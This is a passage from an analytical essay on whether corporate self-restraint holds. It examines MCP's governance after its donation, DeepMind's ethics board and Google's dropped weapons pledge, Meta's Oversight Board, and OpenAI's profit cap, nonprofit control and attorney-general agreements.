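Anthropic gave up the Model Context Protocol name and any right to change the governance rules by itself. Someone from Amazon's cloud business chairs the fund's board, according to Techzine's *Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP, grows to 146 members*. But the board does not decide what goes into the protocol. On the day of the transfer, Model Context Protocol (2025) told users that "little changes", because the same maintainers would keep making the decisions.

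The lead maintainers are David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Both worked for Anthropic in April 2026, four months after the donation, when Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion. They can veto any decision and have no fixed term. The other six core maintainers include employees of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) shows. But the lead maintainers appoint and remove core maintainers, so they could in principle replace people who voted against them.

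The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally". This is true in the sense that no company owns a seat. If Anthropic fired a lead maintainer, that person would keep the role, and Anthropic could not appoint a replacement. But two colleagues at one company make the final decisions about MCP, while Kubernetes limits any employer to two of the seven seats on its elected committee. Kubernetes also started without an elected committee, and MCP may adopt one too, but only if its lead maintainers propose it.

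For now, the threat of a fork probably restrains MCP's lead maintainers more than the written rules do. The protocol is a published document with some supporting code, so it would be easy to copy. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have the engineers to maintain a copy and enough customers to make it the new standard. If the lead maintainers changed MCP to favor Claude, those companies could switch to a fork together.

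### Whether an open protocol reduces a developer's power

Anthropic did give up something of value, because a company that controls how AI models connect to outside tools and data could delay a rival's access, charge for it or add features that work only with its own model. An open standard also makes it easier for customers to leave. A business that has connected 50 internal systems through MCP can replace Claude with another model without rebuilding those connections. Smaller AI developers gain too, because their models can use tools that people built for Claude or ChatGPT.

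But Anthropic sells access to its models, which are more useful when they work with more tools. Like Google with Kubernetes, it opened something that increases demand for what it kept. Rivals might not have relied for long on a standard Anthropic owned, so the control it gave up may have been worth less than the wider adoption it got. Anthropic still runs Claude's connector directory, which had more than 75 entries at the time of the donation.

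Jim Zemlin, who leads the Linux Foundation, has cited Kubernetes as evidence that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control" (quoted in *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, Asimov's Addendum). That may be right for the standard itself, but it doesn't mean the market around it will be open. Anyone can run Kubernetes, but most companies that want a lot of computing power still rent it from a few suppliers, including Google.

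The most powerful AI models need very large numbers of specialized chips to train, and their developers can keep the results secret. OpenAI can fork MCP, but nobody outside Anthropic can fork Claude, because Anthropic does not publish the numerical weights that make the model work. Even someone who had the weights would need expensive hardware to serve many customers, and much more to train a successor. The rough test is whether more people can stop an organization afterwards. The MCP donation lets outsiders stop Anthropic from taking back a connection standard, but it gives them no say in which models Anthropic trains, when it releases them or who may use them.

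## Limits promised inside Google and Meta, 2014 to today

Google and Meta have both tried to restrain themselves while keeping full ownership of what they build. At each company, the founders' shares carry extra votes that give them a voting majority, so other investors can't force them to keep or drop a promise. In 2014 Google promised an ethics board to a lab it was buying, and in 2018 it promised not to build AI weapons. Meta gave a group of outsiders the final say on particular posts. Of the three, only Meta's arrangement still works roughly as its designers intended.

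### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI lab DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, for between $400 million and $650 million, after the lab's talks with Facebook ended. The founders wanted Google's money and computers but worried about what a large company might do with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google agreed to set up an ethics board and reportedly accepted a ban on military uses of the lab's technology.

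A private contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, seems to have gone further. 9to5Google, summarizing an article in the magazine *1843*, reported that the agreement stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI the lab might create. Outsiders did not know who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumored to be members.

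In theory this was a remarkable concession, but neither side has published the contract. It also depended on somebody deciding that AGI had arrived, and researchers still disagree about what would count. Without a fixed date like the end of a president's term, Google and DeepMind could argue for years about whether it was time for the ethics board to act.

Outside overseers also caused trouble, because people who know enough to judge an AI lab's plans often have plans of their own. In 2015 DeepMind held a safety board meeting at the rocket company SpaceX, whose founder, Elon Musk, attended along with the investor Reid Hoffman. Both men soon backed a new competitor, OpenAI. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, quotes a passage on how angry this made Hassabis, who had invited them in good faith and shared the lab's plans.

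DeepMind made a smaller promise about its health work, which used patient records from a London hospital group. It appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers, who could question staff and publish what they found, and it said it would never link the records to Google accounts. In 2018 the reviewers asked how the health team could refuse if Google's parent company, Alphabet, told it to break a promise. That November Google announced it would take over the team, and the panel closed.

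### The end of the talks

DeepMind's leaders evidently didn't think the contract protected them enough, because they spent years asking for a separate legal structure. The options included a partial spinout and a legal form used by nonprofits, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* The leaders argued that no single company should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks the month before. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the lab's work instead.

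Google answered that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into the lab. This was a fair point, since DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. The founders were asking Google to keep paying for the research while giving up control of the results.

DeepMind's founders had been in a much stronger position in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell. In Cox's account of England after 1688, Parliament could restrain the Crown because the Crown kept needing money from Parliament. DeepMind's founders, however, relied on money from Google, the company they wanted to restrain. They could still threaten to resign, and Google badly wanted to keep DeepMind's researchers, but that was not enough to win them a separate company.

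OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google hurried to catch up. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The combined lab builds Gemini, the models Google uses in its search engine and other products, so separating it now would be far harder than in 2021. Hassabis gained more influence over Google's AI than he would have had as head of an independent lab, but he is an employee and Google can take that influence away.

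### The pledge not to build weapons

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When employees found out, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles.

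The principles included a section called "AI applications we will not pursue" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Data Center Dynamics quotes the main items. Google would not build technologies likely to cause "overall harm", or weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

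This was clearer than most corporate principles, but it left room for argument. For example, the principal purpose of a system that labels drone footage is arguably labeling, even if an officer uses the labels to choose a target. Countries disagree about which kinds of surveillance are acceptable. Pichai also said at the time that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

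The pledge probably cost Google some business. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the pledge may not have been decisive. The next spring Google appointed an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then dissolved the council nine days later after staff objected to one member.

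Only employees could punish Google for breaking the pledge, and they lost much of that power. By December 2022 Google was one of four companies sharing a new Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it fired dozens of employees over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to stop working with militaries, but it did not stop. In the formula G < pL + R, p had always been close to zero because no court or regulator could enforce the pledge. By 2024 the gain from military work (G) had grown, and Google had less to fear from its own staff (R).

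### Google's reasons for dropping it

Google removed the whole section on February 4, 2025. According to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), the new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A weapon could meet that standard, and Google decides what oversight is appropriate.

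Hassabis, whose lab had once asked for a ban on military uses, explained the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice president. Their main reasons were that AI had changed a great deal since 2018, as TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025) reports, and that there was a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025). They also argued that democracies should lead the technology's development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. The post did not mention the promises it was replacing, according to an AFP story in Fortune, which also noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

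The argument about democracies is serious, because if authoritarian governments are going to build AI weapons anyway, a company that refuses to help its own government may not make anyone safer. But Google could have made the same argument in 2018, when China had already announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. The changes in the technology are a good reason to rewrite a rule about weapons, but a weaker reason to drop it. Google was also losing work to rivals without keeping AI out of the military, since OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses a year before Google dropped its own.

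Since then Google has done more work for the Pentagon. In July 2025 it was one of four AI developers to win contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December the Pentagon launched an AI service for its roughly three million staff, with Gemini as the first model. Much of this is office work that the old pledge would have allowed. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon over similar restrictions suggests how much more Google might have lost by keeping the pledge.

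Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. Presidents who wanted to escape a term limit usually needed a vote or a court ruling, which gave their opponents time to organize. Google could end its pledge by editing a web page, and its employees learned of the decision at the same time as everyone else.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2018 that Facebook, as Meta was then called, would let an independent body review its decisions about posts. The company was under attack for leaving up hate speech and for removing legitimate speech without explanation. The Oversight Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its charter, in the version the Oversight Board (2023) publishes, gives it final authority over very little:

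| Subject | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| A post the board has reviewed | Restore or remove it as the board decides, unless that could break the law |
| Identical posts in a similar context | Consider whether it is feasible to treat them the same way |
| The board's recommendations | Consider them and report publicly what it has done |
| Meta's own rules about content | Nothing; it can change them without asking the board |
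| The charter | Get the agreement of most of the board and most of the individual trustees before changing it |

Meta chose the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board and helped them choose the other original members. Since then, a committee of the Oversight Board has picked new members, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision Meta dislikes. Although Meta appoints the trustees, members have more protection than the directors of Ben & Jerry's, where the company's owner changed the eligibility rules for directors on its own.

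The charter doesn't give the board or users a way to take Meta to court if it ignores a ruling, but Meta has honored the rulings, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years. The board's power over particular posts has now lasted more than six years, nearly as long as Google's weapons pledge did, and has survived a sharp change in Meta's politics.

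Meta's promise to obey its Oversight Board has probably lasted because it is narrow. Anyone can check whether Meta has restored a post, and restoring one costs the company almost nothing. In 2023 the board received almost 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions, according to Social Media Today, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. The board picks cases that might affect many others, so the ratio understates its influence. Still, Meta has never had to give up anything to obey the board that compares with the government contracts Google's pledge put at stake.

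The board has been cautious about large decisions. In 2021 Meta asked it whether to ban Donald Trump permanently after the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld his suspension but told Meta to decide how long it should last. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, says the board "punted" and has largely faded from public view since.

### How often Meta takes the board's advice

Most of the board's influence comes from recommendations, which Meta may reject. The board's five-year review says Meta has implemented 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* says the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility" of 81 percent of 309 recommendations. That figure is higher but means less, because a company can explore an idea for years without adopting it.

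An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations that Meta was still tracking or had just finished. Of these, 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term projects and Meta planned no further updates on two. The list leaves out everything Meta finished earlier, so these figures don't give an overall success rate, but they do show that some of the work is slow.

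Some of the changes clearly mattered. Meta now tells users which rule it says they broke. The board also objected to the automatic removal of posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people on Meta's list of dangerous individuals. Afterward, the number of widely seen posts containing the word rose by 19.5 percent. Douek (2024) credits the board with real independence and meaningful reforms, despite titling the paper *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*.

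A percentage can be misleading, though. The board had asked Meta to create a way to measure how well it protects elections and to publish the results. In June 2025 Meta said it had done this, and the board welcomed the news in its review but acknowledged that it had not yet seen the framework in use. Sixteen months later, after Meta had wrongly removed an account of the "No Kings" protest movement and restricted the Brazilian president's advertising accounts, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public measures of whether its enforcement worked.

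### The changes of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It also relaxed its rules on hateful speech. For example, it dropped a ban on statements that a protected group doesn't or shouldn't exist, according to CNN (2025).

The board's co-chairs Aswad, McConnell and San Martín at first responded politely, saying in *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement* that they looked forward to helping shape Meta's "renewed push for free speech". A few days later Michael McConnell, a law professor, admitted that the new hate speech rules "came as a surprise to us". Speaking for himself, he said the change looked like "buckling to political pressure" (Hetzner (2025), in *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision to relax hate speech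 restrictions*). Trump, who was about to take office, said his threats against Zuckerberg had "probably" led to the changes.

Meta argued that its systems were removing too much. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes, and it thought fact-checkers had shown political bias. Zuckerberg also called Trump's victory a "cultural tipping point". The board had complained for years about wrongful removals, so Meta could reasonably say it was moving in a direction the board had asked for. But that doesn't explain why Meta didn't consult the board, which it was paying for advice on such questions.

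In April 2025 the Oversight Board decided 11 cases, its first since the announcement. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the board criticized Meta for acting "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and asked it to study how the new rules affected human rights. The board also ordered Meta to remove five posts about migrants and Muslims that the company had left up, three of them from the 2024 riots in Britain, but it had no power to bring back the old rules.

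Meta continued to consult the board. Later that year it asked for advice on extending user-written notes to other countries and, for the first time, let the board review decisions to disable accounts, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). The board remained willing to criticize Meta. In June 2026 it used the new power to raise "serious questions" about Meta's process for banning people (MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026)). That September it called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reported.

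### Who pays the board

Meta gave the Oversight Board's trust $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. These gifts are irrevocable, according to the board's announcement of the second one, so Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, though it can decline to give more. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

In 2026 Meta sharply cut the Oversight Board's funding and told board members it might stop after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Meta wanted savings to help pay for its AI data centers, and it was also sending the board fewer cases. In May it agreed to add $13 million, Reuters reported. That would cover about five months at the rate promised in 2024. Carozza, a co-chair of the board, writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*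 that this secures the board's work through 2028.

The Oversight Board is supposed to restrain Meta, but it has to keep asking the company for money. Meta could let the board close by ending that funding, without defying any of its rulings or changing its charter.

One solution would be for the board to find other clients. It hoped from the start that other platforms would join, but none has. A former OpenAI researcher recently cited the board as an example of the independent oversight that AI companies need, and the board would like to work with them. But in April 2026, Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that Meta had not agreed to let the board formally take on such work.

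## OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control, 2015 to today

Meta's Oversight Board and DeepMind's founders depended on funding from the companies they wanted to restrain. OpenAI tried to avoid that problem by putting a nonprofit in charge of the business.

### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with promises of $1 billion from wealthy backers. The most prominent, Elon Musk, worried about one company owning artificial general intelligence (AGI). The founders wanted to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019).

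OpenAI's work soon became expensive. Its researchers suspected that they could reach AGI by using more and more data and computers, and rivals such as Google owned their own computers. OpenAI also paid high salaries to skilled people, including more than $1.9 million to its research director, Ilya Sutskever, in 2016. Musk reduced his support and left the board in February 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI (2019) explained that investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything beyond it would belong to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Later investors would each negotiate their own cap, which OpenAI expected to be lower.

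The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Three of the board's eight members worked at the company: Sutskever, Greg Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if it cost them their entire stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the top of the documents.

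In the announcement, OpenAI also left itself some room to change its plans, saying that it "may update" its implementation "as the world changes". The people the cap was supposed to benefit had no vote on whether to keep it.

### How much the cap allowed

A $10 million investment under a 100-fold cap could earn $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything. TechCrunch made this calculation in 2019 and reported that some people already doubted whether OpenAI would be any different from other AI startups. OpenAI replied that AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would still go to humanity. That was a reasonable defense, because the cap was meant for the case in which OpenAI's investors might otherwise come to own a large part of the world economy, not for one in which the company was merely successful.

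But investors got close to the cap much sooner than the figure of 100 suggests. According to Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force*, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures put in $50 million when OpenAI was worth about $1 billion. Its cap was therefore $5 billion. Extending Sacra's method to later valuations gives these figures:

| Date | Value of OpenAI | Khosla's stake without a cap | Amount above the cap |
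|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $86 billion | $4.3 billion | None |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $7.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $25 billion | $20 billion |

The real amounts would be lower, because OpenAI sold shares to later investors, which reduced Khosla's percentage. The amounts are also based on a valuation, not on money paid out. Still, after several years of costing early investors nothing, the cap stood to cost them a great deal, and a limit is most likely to fail at that point.

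Outsiders never learned most of the later caps. OpenAI would not disclose the cap for Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects public statements, notes that by 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits". In 2023 news organizations reported that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, but OpenAI did not confirm this. *Smart money*, an article from around that time, describes a cap based on an annual rate of return and says that OpenAI could reinvest all its profits until its board decided that the company had achieved AGI.

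A cap that rises by 20 percent a year doubles in just under four years, so it is a much weaker limit than a fixed cap. An investment that grows by 30 percent a year would reach a fixed tenfold cap in about nine years, but would take about 29 years to reach one that starts at tenfold and rises by 20 percent a year. An investment that grows by less than 20 percent a year would never reach the rising cap.

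### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Altman had publicly acknowledged that the board could fire him, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. On November 17, 2023, four of its six members, including Sutskever, fired him without warning. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and explained little else.

Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors, and investors had no votes. Microsoft, which had by then promised OpenAI about $13 billion, heard the news only shortly before everyone else. In 2019 it had been entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it.

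But the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff, and 90 percent of the technical staff threatened to resign, according to Sacra. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. It already had a license to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers, so the employees could have continued much of their work there, which made their threat something like a fork. Microsoft also had leverage over OpenAI's budget. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* reports that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, mostly as cloud computing credits.

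Bajekal and Perrigo report in TIME that employees and investors revolted, Sutskever changed sides, and OpenAI went through two interim chief executives. The Information estimated that OpenAI's value "nearly went to zero" over the weekend. Altman was back in charge within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. NTD's *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board of directors amid reshuffle* reports that Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors.

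The employees had signed papers putting the mission ahead of their financial stakes, but that promise couldn't compel them to keep working there. They also had a lot of money at stake. Sacra puts their minimum pay at $925,000 a year, only about a third of it in cash, and an investor was about to buy shares at an $86 billion valuation. The directors enforcing OpenAI's limit lost support, whereas the earlier formula assumes that an organization loses support by breaking its limit.

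A Scientific American commentary concluded that capital had ended any illusions about OpenAI's nonprofit structure. Fried and Reiter also count the episode as a failure. But it was a poor test of whether OpenAI would put safety before profit, because the directors never told the staff that a particular product was dangerous. Nobody knows how many employees would have supported them if they had. Altman also made concessions, staying off the board for almost four months and accepting an outside investigation, which found no need to remove him.

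### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors reportedly became uneasy about a nonprofit board that could do this again. Obsolete's *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* explains that OpenAI began planning to remove the board's control to reassure them. Altman told staff in September 2024 that OpenAI would become a more conventional for-profit company, and OpenAI publicly confirmed the plan on December 27, according to Fortune (2024).

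Under the plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake, with no more control over OpenAI than any other minority shareholder, and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI also faced financial pressure, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could sharply reduce a planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

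OpenAI could not easily do this over the objections of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It was a Delaware charity with its assets in California, so both states had authority over it. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, and she hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price. California's Rob Bonta was also investigating.

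On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI still intended to remove the profit caps, and on May 15 it sent California a 13-page letter defending the revised plan. The attorneys general could still have blocked the plan.

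### What replaced the caps

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Every investor now holds ordinary shares with no cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation started with a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft with roughly 27 percent. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The cap had lasted about six years and seven months. Because OpenAI was still losing money, the nonprofit had apparently never received any money under the cap.

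Taylor (2025), the foundation's chair, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, which it could not have done with a right to profits that might never exist.

Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let everyone else collect a total of $500 billion, an invented figure. Until they reached those caps, the nonprofit would have received about 2 percent, the share news reports gave in 2023.

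| Total OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $8 billion | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit until total payouts reach about $676 billion, and increasingly worse beyond that. The nonprofit therefore gained if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but lost in the extraordinary case the cap was designed for. If the caps were going to rise by 20 percent a year, the nonprofit gave up less than the table suggests. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI can judge the trade properly, because the company has not disclosed the caps.

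The foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. That requires growth of about 17 percent a year. OpenAI calls the extra shares "significant" but has not published how many there are. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public.

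### The agreement with California

Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for written promises. The California Department of Justice (2025) published the 28-clause agreement. A few of the clauses determine how much control the nonprofit really has.

Clause 2 gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. These rights come from Class N shares, which only the nonprofit holds. Under clause 7, the company needs the nonprofit's approval to sell itself, change its stated mission or, in most cases, issue other shares that can vote on directors.

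Clause 2 lets the OpenAI nonprofit's board decide whether to give up its Class N shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also controls its company through a special class of shares, but the foundation's articles forbid it to give them up. Clause 5 requires the OpenAI nonprofit's directors to be loyal to the mission, so they would have to believe that giving up the shares served it. The Internet Society's directors believed something similar when they agreed to sell .org, and the OpenAI Foundation could do a great deal of good with the money from selling its control.

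Other shareholders can also remove directors, though they can't choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that removing a director takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, and that shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote, the other investors would have needed the votes of Microsoft or the foundation to reach two-thirds at the start. New share sales will change those proportions.

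Clause 8, the most unusual, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". In the earlier example of a dangerous but profitable product, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the investors' gain against the public's loss, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the gain. They may consider profit on all other issues. Under the 2019 structure, the mission came first in every decision, so clause 8 preserves part of that broader rule. The agreement does not define "safety and security" precisely, so the company could treat lobbying or the timing of a launch as purely commercial.

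Clauses 9 to 11 deal with the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This helps protect against dangers that nobody thought to include in the written safety rules. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring. The full scope of the committee's power depends on a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

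Under clause 19, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a change to the company's charter that would weaken the Class N shares. It must do the same before agreeing to move its headquarters out of California. Voluntarily surrendering the Class N shares would almost certainly count as a change of control, though the clause doesn't mention it explicitly. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, and the nonprofit must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to study the proposal.

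Notice is weaker than a veto because the attorney general can't simply refuse, and has three weeks to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit. Any dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. But because it is a contract rather than a court order like the one that broke up AT&T, a judge will review OpenAI's compliance only if somebody sues.

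### Delaware's conditions

Delaware imposed many of the same conditions in a separate statement. Jennings required the mission-only rule, the nonprofit's power over the company's directors, and a safety committee that can stop a release. She also gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board. The nonprofit must have access to the company's research, models and staff, and it must give Jennings's office advance notice of significant changes in governance.

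Delaware's role matters because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there. The state's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and her office noted that for OpenAI this means "all of humanity". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Attorney General Jennings on the need for power to "hold OpenAI accountable".

A breach is less likely to go unchallenged with a second enforcer. If each attorney general had a 40 percent chance of acting, and they decided independently, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would act. They cooperate closely, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Both are elected, and AT&T's history shows how much a new official can change a company's fear of enforcement.

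### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI had also tried to limit what its largest investor could own. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only "pre-AGI technologies". The nonprofit was to govern anything more advanced, and might have chosen not to sell it. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

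Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows what happened to that limit:

| Date | What would decide that AGI had arrived |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The general definition in OpenAI's Charter |
| 2023, according to later news reports | A system able to earn about $100 billion in profit for early investors |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, confirmed by a panel of independent experts |
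| April 2026 | Nothing, because the contract no longer depended on AGI |

The $100 billion test was easier to measure, but it had little to do with the original purpose. The figure was reportedly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Microsoft would therefore have kept its rights until OpenAI had technology capable of earning that much, however powerful the technology already was.

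The restructuring of October 2025 weakened the clause further. According to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI. The expert panel's decision could still affect, for example, how long Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced most of what remained of the AGI clause with fixed dates. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though OpenAI can now license them to other companies too. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies, and it is hard to read it any other way.

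Both companies had good reasons to want it gone. As AI improved, they faced a growing risk of a dispute over a word whose meaning researchers could not agree on. OpenAI also became freer to work with Amazon and Google. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) cites a report that total payments to Microsoft are now capped. So OpenAI has limited what one investor can receive from it, but the savings will benefit its other shareholders instead of going entirely to the nonprofit.

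These dates only determine when Microsoft's rights end. They do not reserve AGI for the public, and unlike the date in a presidential term limit, they did not make the old limit easier to enforce.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed the charity he helped fund. He wanted to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that $150 billion was at stake.

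In May 2026 a federal jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors. Musk also runs a competing AI company, so a victory for him might have helped the public but would also have helped a rival.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when an organization changes gradually. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, took more money from Microsoft over the next four years, and announced a plan in 2024 to end nonprofit control, which it later withdrew. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to show, but one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline. The California agreement partly avoids this problem because it requires OpenAI to give notice before the most important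 changes.

### The stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market. The company said it had not decided on a date and that some of its plans would be easier as a private company. In July it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both of its boards. It was considering a listing as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

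A stock market listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, since foundations already control several listed companies. The Class N shares could keep the same rights afterwards, but Not For Private Gain (2026) calls on OpenAI to confirm publicly that they will, and that the safety committee's contractual powers will also survive. A public share price would also show within minutes what investors thought of a decision to delay a product, so the directors would know fairly precisely how much money they were expected to set aside.

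### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Critics say this makes the foundation's control illusory, because the people who can dismiss the company's directors are mostly those same directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, concludes that it was never realistic to expect such a board to put the mission ahead of profit.

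OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Parent organizations often share directors with the companies they own, and separate boards might have fought each other as Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever did. But the whole organization had to put the mission first before 2025, and the two boards now have different duties. The same person must put the mission first as a director of the foundation but, except on safety and security, may weigh it against profit as a director of the company. California's agreement requires these directors to attend yearly training on keeping the roles apart, which suggests that the attorney general saw the difficulty. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide the training.

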